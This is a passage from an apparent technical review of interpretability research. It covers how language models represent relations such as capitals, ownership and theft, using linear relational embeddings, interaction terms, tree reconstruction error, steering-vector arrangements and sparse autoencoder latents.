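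The lens is less accurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Maps to continents are more faithful than it predicts because there are few possible answers, while maps to parents and CEOs are even less faithful than it predicts because almost every subject has a different answer.

The correlation also varies by model, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 across six other models. For one version of Qwen3, it was 0.34 with the original neutral prompt and 0.73 after the researchers put "Entity:" in front. They chose the layer and β for each LRE on the same subjects they used to score it, so its faithfulness score may be somewhat inflated. The smallest relations have only about 20 subjects. The main result is a correlation, so it does not show that the LRE uses the information that the lens reads.

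Within a relation, the lens poorly predicts which individual facts the LRE will get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Ambiguous names are part of the problem. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was the start of "whistleblower", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for whistleblowing cases. Another problem is that an answer's first token can be uninformative. The model answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university it had to name, so a map could match that answer without identifying the university.

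Frequency and the lens may partly measure the same thing, since a model trained on many texts with "Paris" near "France" is probably also disposed to output "Paris" when given text about France. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with how often subjects and answers appeared in the same documents, and at 0.57 with how often the answers appeared at all. Both correlations are lower than the lens's 0.74.

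### Linear relations that the Jacobian misses

A relation may still be linear when faithfulness is low, because the Jacobian is only one way of finding a linear map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe instead. They asked a model a question about a sentence, such as what tense it was in, and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer. They then trained the probe to predict those probabilities from the model's hidden state for the sentence without the question.

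The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to test four questions about a sentence: its language, its tense, whether it is true and whether it is an opinion. At the middle layer of Llama, the probe's top answer usually matched the model's on all four. LREs came close to the probe only on truthfulness. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from thousands of sentences, while each LRE used a small set. The two methods also needed different prompts.

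A probe can also succeed trivially, since it can reproduce a constant answer without using the hidden state. When asked whether a sentence was an opinion, Gemma gave almost the same answer nearly every time. Valer and colleagues propose a score for detecting such cases, where 1 means that the answers never vary, and Gemma's opinion question scored 0.91.

Many different networks can assign the same probabilities to every next token. *All or None* (Marconato et al., 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if one network represents a relation linearly, so do all networks that make the same predictions. Linearity in this sense would then depend on a model's predictions rather than on how it stores what it has learned. However, the paper's definition of linearity applies to final hidden states, while LREs start from a middle layer, where networks with identical predictions could still differ.

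### Shared properties instead of separate relations

Christ and colleagues tested whether each LRE is specific to its relation by applying it to the subjects of all the other relations. For example, the map from a city to its country can also take a dish or a person's name as input. If it outputs the right country for those too, it does not depend on anything particular to cities.

Most of the 47 original relations had little in common, so the researchers built a set of 79 with more overlap. These relations formed blocks within which the maps were largely interchangeable. One block contained relations whose answer is a country, such as the country where a landmark stands or where people mainly speak a given language. Another contained antonyms, where the maps for adjectives also worked on nouns and vice versa. Faithfulness was zero between blocks with no common property. The block structure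 also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

The maps from occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a stereotypical gender also worked on one another's inputs, with a faithfulness of about 0.65. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. This is weaker evidence than the country block, because the only answers were "man" and "woman", so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5.

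The researchers had expected all the gender relations to form one block, but these split into one block for roles, such as occupations, and another for the names of actors, athletes and other people. The relations they had grouped under age, such as the map from "sheep" to "lamb" and the map from "interns" to "young", did not work on one another at all. The maps may therefore not share a property that people find obvious.

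Other overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter worked well for superlatives, probably because "strong" and "strongest" begin with the same token. Another block contained maps that only had to copy part of the subject, such as the map from a theorem to the mathematician in its name.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as country or gender, and do not encode specific relations. "City in country" would then decompose into a property to extract, the country, and a kind of subject, a city, which the hidden state already specifies. In the first section's terms, this supports separating relations from their participants, and it identifies a part that several relations share. But it doesn't show that a relation can combine several properties, as theft would have to.

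The researchers also tested how much the maps overlap by compressing them. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a *tensor network*, a set of small grids that together generate all the matrices. In effect, each relation's matrix becomes a weighted sum of a few shared ones:

W(relation) = c₁·M₁ + c₂·M₂ + … + cₖ·Mₖ

The network calculates the weights, c₁ to cₖ, from a vector that represents the relation. It also projects every subject into a smaller space before applying any relation. For example, a network that reduces each subject and answer to 50 numbers and each relation to 8 has only about 462,000 parameters.

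Networks with fewer than a million parameters gave more correct answers than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%. Networks that small have to represent the subjects of all 47 relations with the same hundred numbers or fewer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers trained the networks on correct answers, while the Jacobian maps used eight examples per relation and no training. On facts held out from training in the larger set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving each relation's most common answer.

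Shared properties can't explain all of this compression, because the 47 original relations overlap so little. Christ and colleagues suggest that the maps have further structure in common. One possibility is that every LRE has to convert information from its middle-layer form to the form used in the last layer, and that this step is much the same for capitals and sports.

If relations were mixtures of a few shared components, the network should be able to build a map for a relation it had never seen. Christ and colleagues trained it on some of the 79 relations and tested it on 20 held-out ones. It did better than always giving the most common answer on 15 of them, but it worked well only when the training data contained a relation so similar that the two maps were interchangeable. The network had learned to choose the right block, but not to combine properties into a map for a new kind of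 relation.

The result for arithmetic was very different. The researchers trained a network on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and it produced maps for held-out sums and differences with an average faithfulness of 0.96. When random vectors replaced the relations' own, the network could memorise its training examples but did far worse on new ones, so it must have used what the original vectors encode about the operation. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, in which "plus 7" lies between "plus 6" and "plus 8". Verbs of possession form no such series, and there is no obvious reason for the map for "steal" to lie between those for other verbs.

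### What the matrix and the constant contribute

An LRE has two parts, a matrix term βWs that depends on the subject and a constant b. Rohweder and colleagues took pairs of relations and combined the constant from one with the matrix from the other. They did this for a country's capital and its largest city, using 22 countries where the two differ, such as Australia, and for an athlete's sport and playing position.

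| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Entity lens instead of matrix | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The last four columns show the number of correct answers. The matrix for the largest city still produced 12 capitals when combined with the capital's constant. So the constant seems to specify the relation, while the matrix supplies information about the subject that several relations can use. The lens column is for a version of the lens that doesn't subtract the other entities. This version could replace the matrix almost completely for athletes but only partly for countries.

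This decomposition is more specific than the blocks because it separates two relations whose answers are both cities. However, the evidence comes from two pairs of similar relations, and even the unmodified map produced only 12 of the 22 capitals. The map did worse on countries that are rarer in text, sometimes giving a famous city instead of the capital, such as Geneva for Switzerland. A person's father and mother would have been a stronger test, but the maps for those relations almost never produced the right name even before modification.

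The constant matters less for relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, than for other relations. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared the full map with the matrix alone. For word forms, GPT-J's answers matched the full map's 95% of the time and the matrix's 90% of the time. For other relations, the figures were 61% and 40%.

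They also tested the relation between things and their colours in several languages, using Llama-7b. The full map matched the model's answer 70% of the time, compared with 19% for the matrix alone and 45% for adding only the constant to the subject's hidden state. A constant can raise the scores of all colour words at once, whereas a plural depends almost entirely on the noun. The matrix and the constant may therefore contribute different amounts in different relations.

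### From capitals to owners and thieves

None of these studies tested ownership or theft. The closest relation they tested is probably the one between a product and the company that makes it, which is different from ownership.

The format of an LRE suits the relation from a thing to its owner better than the relation from an owner to their belongings, because a thing usually has one owner, as Instagram belongs to Meta. Even so, the map from things to owners would probably be unfaithful except for famous pairs, because the answers would be names of people and companies, as they are for CEOs and fathers. In the relation from owners to belongings, Ann may own a bike, a flat and a cat, but the map produces a single vector for her, and faithfulness is measured only on the top token. That vector could still give all three a high score, so a fairer test would count how many of her belongings appear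 near the top.

A more serious difference is that LREs recover what a model already associates with a subject, whereas who owns what in a story about Ann and Bob depends on the text. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while the LRE, applied to the last mention of "England", gave it 54% of the time. This helps to reveal what a model knows when it outputs a falsehood, but a map that ignores the passage cannot track who owns a bike. Researchers would have to build the map from stories and check that its answer changes when Bob sells the bike to Cal.

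Theft is even harder to represent this way, because it is an event with several participants. One map could go from a stolen object to the thief and another from the object to the victim. If an object has been stolen twice, these maps would need to return two thieves and two victims, but they wouldn't show which thief stole from which victim.

A map with several inputs, such as A·taker + B·owner + b, couldn't separate thefts from recoveries any better than a linear classifier on role-tagged participants. To do better, it would need as input a hidden state in which the model has already compared the taker with the owner, perhaps at the end of the passage.

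Valer and colleagues' format avoids some of these problems because the subject can be a whole passage and the question can be "Does this passage describe a theft?" A successful probe would show that the answer is linearly decodable before the model processes the question, but not that the answer has parts.

Researchers could use cross-evaluation to look for parts that relations share. They could build maps that decode the buyer, borrower or thief of a bike, then test each map on the other two kinds of story. If all three maps extract the person who ends up with the bike, as Schank's ATRANS would suggest, each should work on the others' stories. Maps for the seller, lender and victim might also work on one another's stories. The stories would need extra characters, such as a witness, so that a map couldn't succeed just by picking out whoever wasn't the original owner.

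Exchanging matrices could then test whether the model distinguishes owning a bike from merely having it. A constant can raise the scores of cities that are known as capitals, but it can't favour owners if Ann and Bob are each the owner and the mere holder equally often, because it adds the same amount to a given name's score in every story. The matrix would therefore have to make the distinction. In a story about a theft, putting the matrix for "has" into the map for "owns" should change the answer from the victim to the thief. If the answer stays the same, the two matrices extract something coarser, such as a person connected with the bike, and at least one of the maps gives the wrong person.

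## Measuring how far a representation is the sum of its parts

If a model represents theft as an additive composite, the separate contributions of "taken" and "belongs to someone else" to its hidden states should fully account for that representation. To test this, a researcher needs hidden states for every combination of the two parts, including those that aren't thefts. She can then subtract the separate contributions and measure the remainder, which is the interaction term.

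### Subtracting the contribution of each part

Let i be either "taken" or "not taken", let c be either "one's own" or "another's", and let M[i,c] be the average hidden state over many passages of that kind. Houghton and colleagues split such averages into four vectors:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the average over all cells of the table, α(i) is the average for row i minus μ, and β(c) is the average for column c minus μ. The interaction term, γ(i,c), is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting the other three terms. The formula therefore holds for any table, and the only open question is how large γ is.

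To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose each number is the hidden state's average position along one direction, taken over passages about a bike.

| | One's own | Another's | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Taken | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The overall average is 1, "taken" adds 0.5, and "another's" adds 0.5. The total is 2, which matches the table's value for thefts. The other three cells also match, so γ is zero everywhere.

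Now change the theft cell from 2 to 5 and leave the rest alone.

| | One's own | Another's | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not taken | 0 (γ = 0.75) | 1 (γ = −0.75) | 0.5 |
| Taken | 1 (γ = −0.75) | 5 (γ = 0.75) | 3 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 |

The overall average is now 1.75, and "taken" and "another's" each add 1.25. These sum to 4.25 for thefts, so γ is 0.75. Squaring each term and summing over the four cells gives 6.25 for "taken", 6.25 for "another's" and 2.25 for γ. The interaction, γ, therefore accounts for 15% of the variation in the table. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the same share to check whether a transformer's state is the sum of a contribution from the task and one from the current token.

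It may seem odd that thefts are 3 units higher than before but γ is only 0.75, and that γ is just as large in cells that didn't change. The reason is that the averages for "taken" and "another's" both include the thefts, so they absorb most of the increase. In a two-by-two table, γ for thefts is always a quarter of one contrast:

γ(theft) = (5 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

Leaving the thefts out and predicting them from the other three cells avoids this dilution. The prediction is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which misses by the full 3 units. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labelled with three or four concepts such as "location" or "genre". They averaged the vectors for each combination of concepts, then predicted each average from the others by addition. The predictions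 improved with depth in SBERT, a model that produces sentence vectors, but got worse again at the top.

Guo and colleagues point out that such a test covers only the concepts on the researcher's list. In the invented table, the cell for taking another's property contains borrowed bikes as well as stolen ones, because the table leaves out consent. If the model represents the two very differently, the average for that cell depends on how many of the passages describe loans. A proper test would include consent, which requires eight cells instead of four and a further interaction term for all three parts together.

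### What an interaction term does and doesn't show

γ can be non-zero even when theft is computed entirely from its parts. The ReLU neuron from the first section computes theft only from taking and another's property, and it outputs 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. The mean output μ is 0.25, "taken" and "another's" each add 0.25, and γ is the remaining 0.25 of the output for thefts.

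In a direction that is active only for thefts, "taken", "another's" and γ each account for exactly a third of the variation, so two thirds of the variation counts as additive. Four unrelated vectors, one per cell, would also produce shares of about a third each. A large additive share is therefore weak evidence that the model stores theft as a sum.

The directions of the three terms are more informative than their sizes. If the hidden states in the four cells differ only along a single theft direction, all three terms lie along that direction. If the four cells have unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, the three terms are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the state is a sum, γ is zero and the other two terms each have their own direction.

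The result also depends on what the rows and columns represent. Suppose the rows represent who takes a bike (Ann or Bob), the columns represent who owns it (Ann or Bob), and each cell is 1 for a theft and 0 for a recovery. Every row and column contains one theft and one recovery, so each averages 0.5. All the variation is in γ, which here contains the whole relation between the two people.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, found a relation of this kind in the interaction terms of Llama 3.1 8B and six other models. Their prompts mention the interval between dates in two months, such as January and March, and ask which month is equally far from a third, such as May. In this example, the model has to infer the two-month gap because the prompt doesn't state it. The researchers varied the three months independently and split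 the last token's hidden state into a contribution from each month and interaction terms for each pair of months and for all three together.

The gap between the first two months can't be determined from either month alone, so only their interaction can contain it. In the middle layers of Llama, that interaction depended mainly on the gap. From about layer 18 of 32, the interaction among all three months depended mainly on the answer. When the researchers subtracted the interaction between the first two months around layers 15 to 17, the model's answers got much worse. An interaction term can evidently be an important part of how a model handles a relation, not just an error in the additive account.

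However, the interactions between the other pairs of months were also organised by the gap between the months, and subtracting those interactions made almost no difference. Control experiments suggest that this pattern can arise simply because two months appear in the same prompt. An orderly interaction between taker and owner would therefore need the same check before anyone concluded that the model uses it to recognise thefts. Months also form a cycle, so a model can subtract one from another, whereas for Ann and Bob it only has to determine whether they are the same person.

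### Tree reconstruction error

The table of averages assumes that parts combine by addition and that the researcher can find examples for every cell. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a more general measure called *tree reconstruction error*. The researcher starts by writing down the parts of each input and the order in which they combine, as a tree. She also chooses a function that combines two vectors into one, and a way of measuring the distance between vectors. A computer then searches for one vector per part, so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the ones the model actually produces:

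TRE(x) = distance between f(x) and f̂(d)

Here f(x) is the model's vector for the input x, and f̂(d) is the best reconstruction from its tree, d. The error is zero for every input only if the model's vectors combine exactly as the researcher proposed. If she combines vectors by addition and measures error by squared distance, the error for each cell of the second bike table is γ², or about 0.56, so the interaction term is a special case of this measure.

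The method suits verbs because it infers the vectors for the parts of a verb's meaning, so researchers don't have to supply them. "Steal" is one word, and the model may never produce a vector for "taking what belongs to another."

The error depends on the choice of combining function. For pairs of coloured shapes, plain addition would lose track of which colour goes with which shape, so Andreas multiplied each side by its own matrix before adding, as with the role matrices for takers and owners. The function also has to be restricted, as the first section explained. Andreas proves that otherwise some function always brings the error to zero, provided that every input has its own tree. A researcher who tried more and more flexible functions on "steal" would eventually find one that fits, without learning anything about its parts.

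A low error can also be trivial because the representation leaves out the distinction being studied. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects and a listener has to identify them. Languages with lower errors had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and new objects (a correlation of 0.50), but the networks using them also tended to score lower overall (0.57). Many of these languages came from trivial strategies, such as sending the same message whatever the speaker saw. A constant message is easy to build from parts, and so is a hidden state that doesn't distinguish theft from borrowing. The researcher should first check with a probe that the model distinguishes the two.

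Andreas tested whether the measure matches people's ratings of how compositional noun compounds are, using an older method that learns one fixed vector per word or two-word phrase. Phrases that people rated as less compositional had somewhat higher errors, with a correlation of −0.34 between rating and error. "Polo shirt" was among the easiest to reconstruct by addition, and "nest egg" and "lip service" were among the hardest.

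This agreement mostly disappeared in transformers. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, predicted the vectors of 823,000 phrases from the vectors of their two halves, in BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. A weighted sum plus a constant usually worked best. The predictions looked extremely accurate at first, but the vectors of nearly all phrases in these models point in similar directions, so Liu and Neubig also compared each prediction with the vector of a random phrase. They then asked people to rate how compositional idioms and ordinary phrases with the same grammar were, and the ratings mostly failed to match the prediction errors.

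"Steal the bike" may not be easier to reconstruct from its parts than "steal the show", even though only the first phrase is about theft. Similarity between vectors can also depend on wording. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was, and closer than the vector for "ball is red-colored", which has the same meaning. The sum of the vectors for "stolen" and "bike" might likewise be close to the vector for "stolen bike" even if the model doesn't represent who owns the bike.

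### Words as nouns and verbs

Houghton and colleagues applied the four-term formula to words that belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. If a model's vector for "walk" as a verb is just the sum of a part shared by all uses of "walk" and a part shared by all verbs, then γ should be zero.

They first tested the method on small networks and artificial languages. Each language had 60 words, four classes and 400 contexts, and the researchers controlled how strongly the word, the class, their combination and the context affected the next token. Even when the combination had no effect, 45% of the runs with ReLU networks had a detectable interaction, compared with the nominal rate of 5%. The interaction was tiny, with a median of about 0.6% of the structure due to words and classes in the widest networks. Linear networks can't create such an interaction,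 because a linear function of a sum is also a sum. A small but statistically significant γ for theft could therefore come from the neurons' nonlinearity rather than from anything special about theft.

The researchers then tested six pretrained transformers with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared 78 words as nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns as subjects and objects. Because γ is a remainder, it also includes random differences between the sentences that contain each word. To remove these, the researchers split the sentences in half, calculated γ separately for each half, and took the dot product of the two results. Differences that appear in only one half cancel out on average.

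The table gives the shares in the deepest layer, as ranges across the six models.

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The interaction was under 1% in the input layer, where a model hasn't yet combined "walk" with the words before it and so can't distinguish the noun from the verb. The interaction grew as the models processed the text. The interaction percentages are shares of only the variation due to words and classes. Most of the variation in the hidden states, 56–72%, came from the particular context.

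With two classes, a large share for the word is less impressive than it looks. Even if the noun and verb uses of "walk" had unrelated vectors, averaging them would credit half of their variation to the word and half to the interaction. The reported shares imply that, once the class averages are subtracted, the cosine between the noun and verb uses is just under 0.5 in Pythia 1.4B and just under 0.8 in the largest BabyLM model.

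The difference between these two families of models doesn't depend on model size. For nouns and verbs, the interaction was 23–24% in all three Pythia models and 10–12% in all three BabyLM models. Pythia trained on about a hundred times as much text, though the kind of text also differed. If the amount of text explains the difference, that would fit a view held by some linguists and discussed by Houghton and colleagues, that people store frequent combinations whole even when they could work them out from the parts. "Steal" is a common verb, so a model might have a lot of specific information about thefts even if it could also derive theft from taking and ownership.

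Between 11% and 24% of the interaction lay in the space spanned by the word and class terms for nouns and verbs, compared with 2–6% for a space chosen at random. A neuron that responds only to a particular combination could produce this overlap, as the table with 0, 0, 0 and 1 shows, but so could other mechanisms. Whatever the cause, deleting the directions for taking and ownership from a hidden state would probably also delete some of the information specific to theft.

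The interaction also contains information about class that is specific to each word. Houghton and colleagues removed the average difference between nouns and verbs from each hidden state and trained a separate probe for each word. In Pythia 1.4B, these probes still distinguished the word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear prediction from the previous token's hidden state explained only 8–21% of the interaction in the deepest layer across the models, even though preceding words offer clues to class, such as "the" before a noun.

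These are grammatical classes, and "walk" as a verb is not a relational concept in the way that theft is. But the results do show the need for a baseline. If even ordinary words have a sizeable interaction with their part of speech, an interaction between "taken" and "another's" proves little. The researcher should compare it with the interaction between "taken" and something irrelevant, such as the bike being red. If γ is as large for taking a red bike as for taking someone else's, she has no reason to infer a feature for theft.

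### Relations in the arrangement of many concepts

The methods described so far look for a relation inside one hidden state, as a part that a researcher can add or subtract. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for relations in how a model arranges whole groups of concepts. For instance, boiling water corresponds to 100 °C and icy water to about 1 °C, but the descriptions of water are far from the temperatures in the model's space.

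The researchers represented each concept by a *steering vector*, the average hidden state over texts that express the concept minus the average over texts that do not. Adding such a vector to a model's hidden states should make it write about that concept. They then calculated *moves*, which are differences between two steering vectors from the same group:

move(icy water → boiling water) = v(boiling water) − v(icy water)

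The matching move among the temperatures is from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the two groups shared a direction for "warmer", matching moves would be parallel. In Gemma 2 2B, they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07.

Next, the researchers compared the moves within each group. Suppose the move from icy to boiling water is more similar to the one from cold to hot water than to the one from cool to warm. If the temperatures have the same arrangement as the words, the move from 1 °C to 100 °C should be more similar to the one from 8 °C to 55 °C than to the one from 15 °C to 35 °C. With 18 water words and 49 moves, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave an average of 0.31. This chance level is above zero because two moves that start or end at the same concept are similar in any arrangement.

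Matching moves can be perpendicular and still agree, like the streets on two copies of a map when one copy is turned by 90 degrees. Every street is then perpendicular to the same street on the other copy, but the angles between streets within each copy stay the same. Someone who knows about the rotation can find any place on either map.

Cowley and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 latents to check whether the two groups share features that the steering vectors obscure. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features. Across all the pairs, the overlap was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.012 for mismatched pairs.

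Some pairs shared one general feature. Six of the seven expressions such as "icy water" and "warm water" each shared a feature for temperature measurements with its matching number, and ice, snow and three other words shared one for winter weather. Such a feature could mark something as a temperature, or as cold, but could not show that boiling water belongs with 100 °C and warm water with 35 °C, a correspondence that seems to be in the arrangement.

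An arrangement of this kind is not a component of any single concept, so deleting one direction would not remove it, and a probe or SAE that examines hidden states one at a time would miss it. The additive formula would miss it too. With temperatures as rows and the two groups as columns, the formula would put nearly half of the variation due to temperature in γ and would not show that the two groups follow the same pattern. Some relations may therefore belong to many concepts at once, and it would be a mistake to look for their parts in one vector.

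The temperature result may have a simpler explanation. Shuffling the labels destroys the order from cold to hot, so the test shows that the correct order beats random ones. Any two scales that run smoothly from low to high might pass, such as temperatures and prices. The number vectors were also weak, and only 40% of those for Celsius reached a quarter of the maximum score for steering the model's output.

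Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors, two of which have no such scale. They matched words for war with words for argument ("attack" with "criticise"), food with ideas ("digest" with "comprehend"), and size with importance ("tiny" with "negligible"). The training texts used every word literally. In Gemma, all three metaphors had significant agreement at all four layers tested, and the results for war and size also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The result for food was fragile, and at one layer, removing a single pair whose vectors didn't steer well eliminated it.

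Grammar might explain part of this agreement, because these lists almost always match verbs with verbs and nouns with nouns, and random pairings break that pattern. The case for arrangement *instead of* shared directions is also weaker for the metaphors than for temperature, because their matching moves had cosines between 0.07 and 0.25, which is low but higher than random pairings usually reached.

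The experiment closest to ownership and theft compared professions that have the same roles. For example, the doctor, patient and clinic in medicine correspond to the lawyer, client and law firm in law. The experiment used six roles in each of five professions, giving ten pairs of professions to compare. Only two pairs, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, had significantly more agreement than chance.

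The agreement was high, between 0.77 and 0.92, but random pairings often did nearly as well. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too similar for the method. Steering vectors from different professions had average cosines of 0.70 to 0.78, not far below the 0.84 to 0.87 within a profession, so other similarities may obscure the roles. Six roles also allow few comparisons, so the failures are weak evidence that the model lacks a common arrangement.

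For all ten pairs of professions, however, matching moves were more parallel than chance would predict, with cosines between 0.25 and 0.55. Going from "doctor" to "patient" thus seems to involve some of the same change as going from "lawyer" to "client", although the cosines are averages over all the moves between roles. Unlike the matching temperatures, these roles seem to share a component. Part of the similarity could come from vocabulary, since "dental patient" and "patient" share a word.

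Roles in a theft may behave more like the professions than like the temperatures. A thief, a borrower and a buyer all end up with something that another person had, and stories about them use much of the same language. A researcher could test whether the move from "thief" to "victim" is parallel to the move from "borrower" to "lender", and then compare theft with something more distant, such as plagiarism, where the plagiarist corresponds to the thief and the original author to the victim. Parallel moves would suggest a shared feature that an SAE might find. If the moves were perpendicular but the arrangements agreed, theft and plagiarism would still be similar, but the similarity would not be a part of either concept. To learn whether the model uses that similarity, the researcher would still need to disturb the arrangement and observe the model's answers. Cowley and colleagues have not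 yet done this for any of their examples.

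## What sparse autoencoders show about relation features

Probes, linear maps and tables of averages all require a researcher to choose the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of candidate features from hidden states alone, so it could find parts of the concept of theft that no lawyer or linguist has proposed. But its training can also produce a single SAE feature for theft when the model stores only the parts.

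### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of activations f, one number per latent, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the hidden state:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus c. The function σ, often ReLU, sets low values to zero, which leaves most latents inactive on any given token. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the quantity that training minimises as

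‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

plus a term that some versions need to revive unused latents. The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which in the simplest version is the sum of the activations, and λ controls how much accuracy the SAE sacrifices to keep that sum small. Other versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

Training produces unlabelled directions. To label them, researchers collect passages on which a latent is active, give another language model the passages and the activations, and prompt it to describe what the passages have in common. This is cheap enough to do for whole dictionaries. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

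### Latents labelled as ownership and theft

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a layer 8 latent from GPT-2 small with two automatic labels. The label from GPT-3.5 Turbo describes a relation, "ownership relationships within sentences", while the label from GPT-4o mini describes the phrase "owned by".

The website also lists the next words that each latent makes more likely, and this latent's words fit "owned by" better. "Shareholders", "heirs", "investors" and "taxpayers" could all complete the phrase. "Virtue", also near the top of the list, doesn't name an owner but often follows "by". The latent is active on about one token in 780, which is probably far more often than "owned by" appears in web text, so it may respond to several phrases that end in "by".

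Other latents with ownership labels on Neuronpedia seem to respond to a legal or financial topic. One in layer 3, labelled "legal ownership and rights", promotes "rights", "stake" and the ending of "ownership". A similar latent in layer 7 also promotes "deed". A third, in the same layer 8 dictionary as the "owned by" latent, promotes "subsidiary" and "holding", and one of its labels mentions the ownership of companies.

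A latent can also get a label about ownership because it responds to possessive grammar. Neuronpedia's strongest examples for one latent labelled "possession or ownership" are all the word "their", in phrases such as "their purchases", "their loan payments" and "their friends", the last of which does not describe ownership. Another latent with a similar label on Neuronpedia promotes "doubts", "detractors" and "fingerprints", which often follow a possessive but rarely refer to property.

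For one theft latent, Neuronpedia shows many passages with the activation on each highlighted word. The table gives the highest activation for some of these words.

| Word | Highest activation | Context |
|---|---|---|
| theft | 31.5 | Crime statistics |
| robbery | 17.7 | A list of crimes against people |
| larceny | 16.5 | Grounds for an arrest |
| burglary | 13.0 | A prison sentence |
| espionage | 7.5 | Economic espionage |
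| extortion | 6.8 | A drug cartel |
| smuggling | 5.1 | Weapons for terrorist groups |
| stealing | 4.4 | Money taken from a drug courier |
| Crimea | 3.2 | Global food supply |

This latent seems to represent the noun "theft" most strongly and other words for crime more weakly, rather than the relation between a thief and a victim. "Stealing money from a drug courier" describes that relation, but it activates the latent less than smuggling does, which needn't involve taking anyone's property. "Theft" scores 28.0 even in a technical passage about cryptographic keys, and the response to "Crimea" comes from its first token, "Crime".

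GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its activation on a word can't depend on participants mentioned later. In "the theft of more than $2,000", for example, the activation on "theft" can't depend on the amount stolen.

The verb "steal" may have its own latent. The layer 8 dictionary with the "owned by" latent also has one that Neuronpedia labels as theft and stealing. It promotes "glances", "credit" and "away", which can all follow "steal", but stealing a glance doesn't involve taking property. Another latent, which Neuronpedia labels as stolen items, promotes "stolen" and "goods". These dictionaries may therefore have separate latents for different word forms, such as "steal" and "stolen", rather than for taking and for ownership by someone else.

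A latent's label can be misleading. In a layer 8 dictionary twice as large, Neuronpedia labels one latent "references to robbery or theft-related concepts", but the word endings the latent promotes include "bing", "bers" and "inson". These would complete "robbing", "robbers" and "Robinson", so the latent may respond partly to the letters "rob".

Labels for latents in larger models also leave it unclear whether a latent responds to the relation itself. A latent in Gemma 2 9B has two labels on Neuronpedia, "ownership or being owned" and "ownership and corporate structure". A researcher could test it on sentences such as "The bike is Bob's", "The bike belongs to Bob" and "Bob lent Ann his bike", and on controls such as "Bob's friends" and a passage about property law. A latent for ownership should be active on all three bike sentences and inactive on the controls.

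### Why a latent for theft need not be a unit

A latent that is active on every theft and on nothing else could still be something the SAE assembled from parts. For example, suppose the hidden state for a theft is v(taking) + v(another's property), where the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with a latent for each part reconstructs this state perfectly with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with one latent pointing halfway between the parts also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. A sparsity penalty on total activation therefore favours the merged latent, even though the model has no separate direction for theft.

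Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs make this mistake when the true features are known. They trained a small network on inputs that always contained one feature from each of two pairs. For a bike, the pairs could be "taken" or "not taken" and "another's" or "one's own". The network stored the features in two dimensions, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions:

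- taken (1, 0), not taken (−1, 0)
- another's (0, 1), one's own (0, −1)

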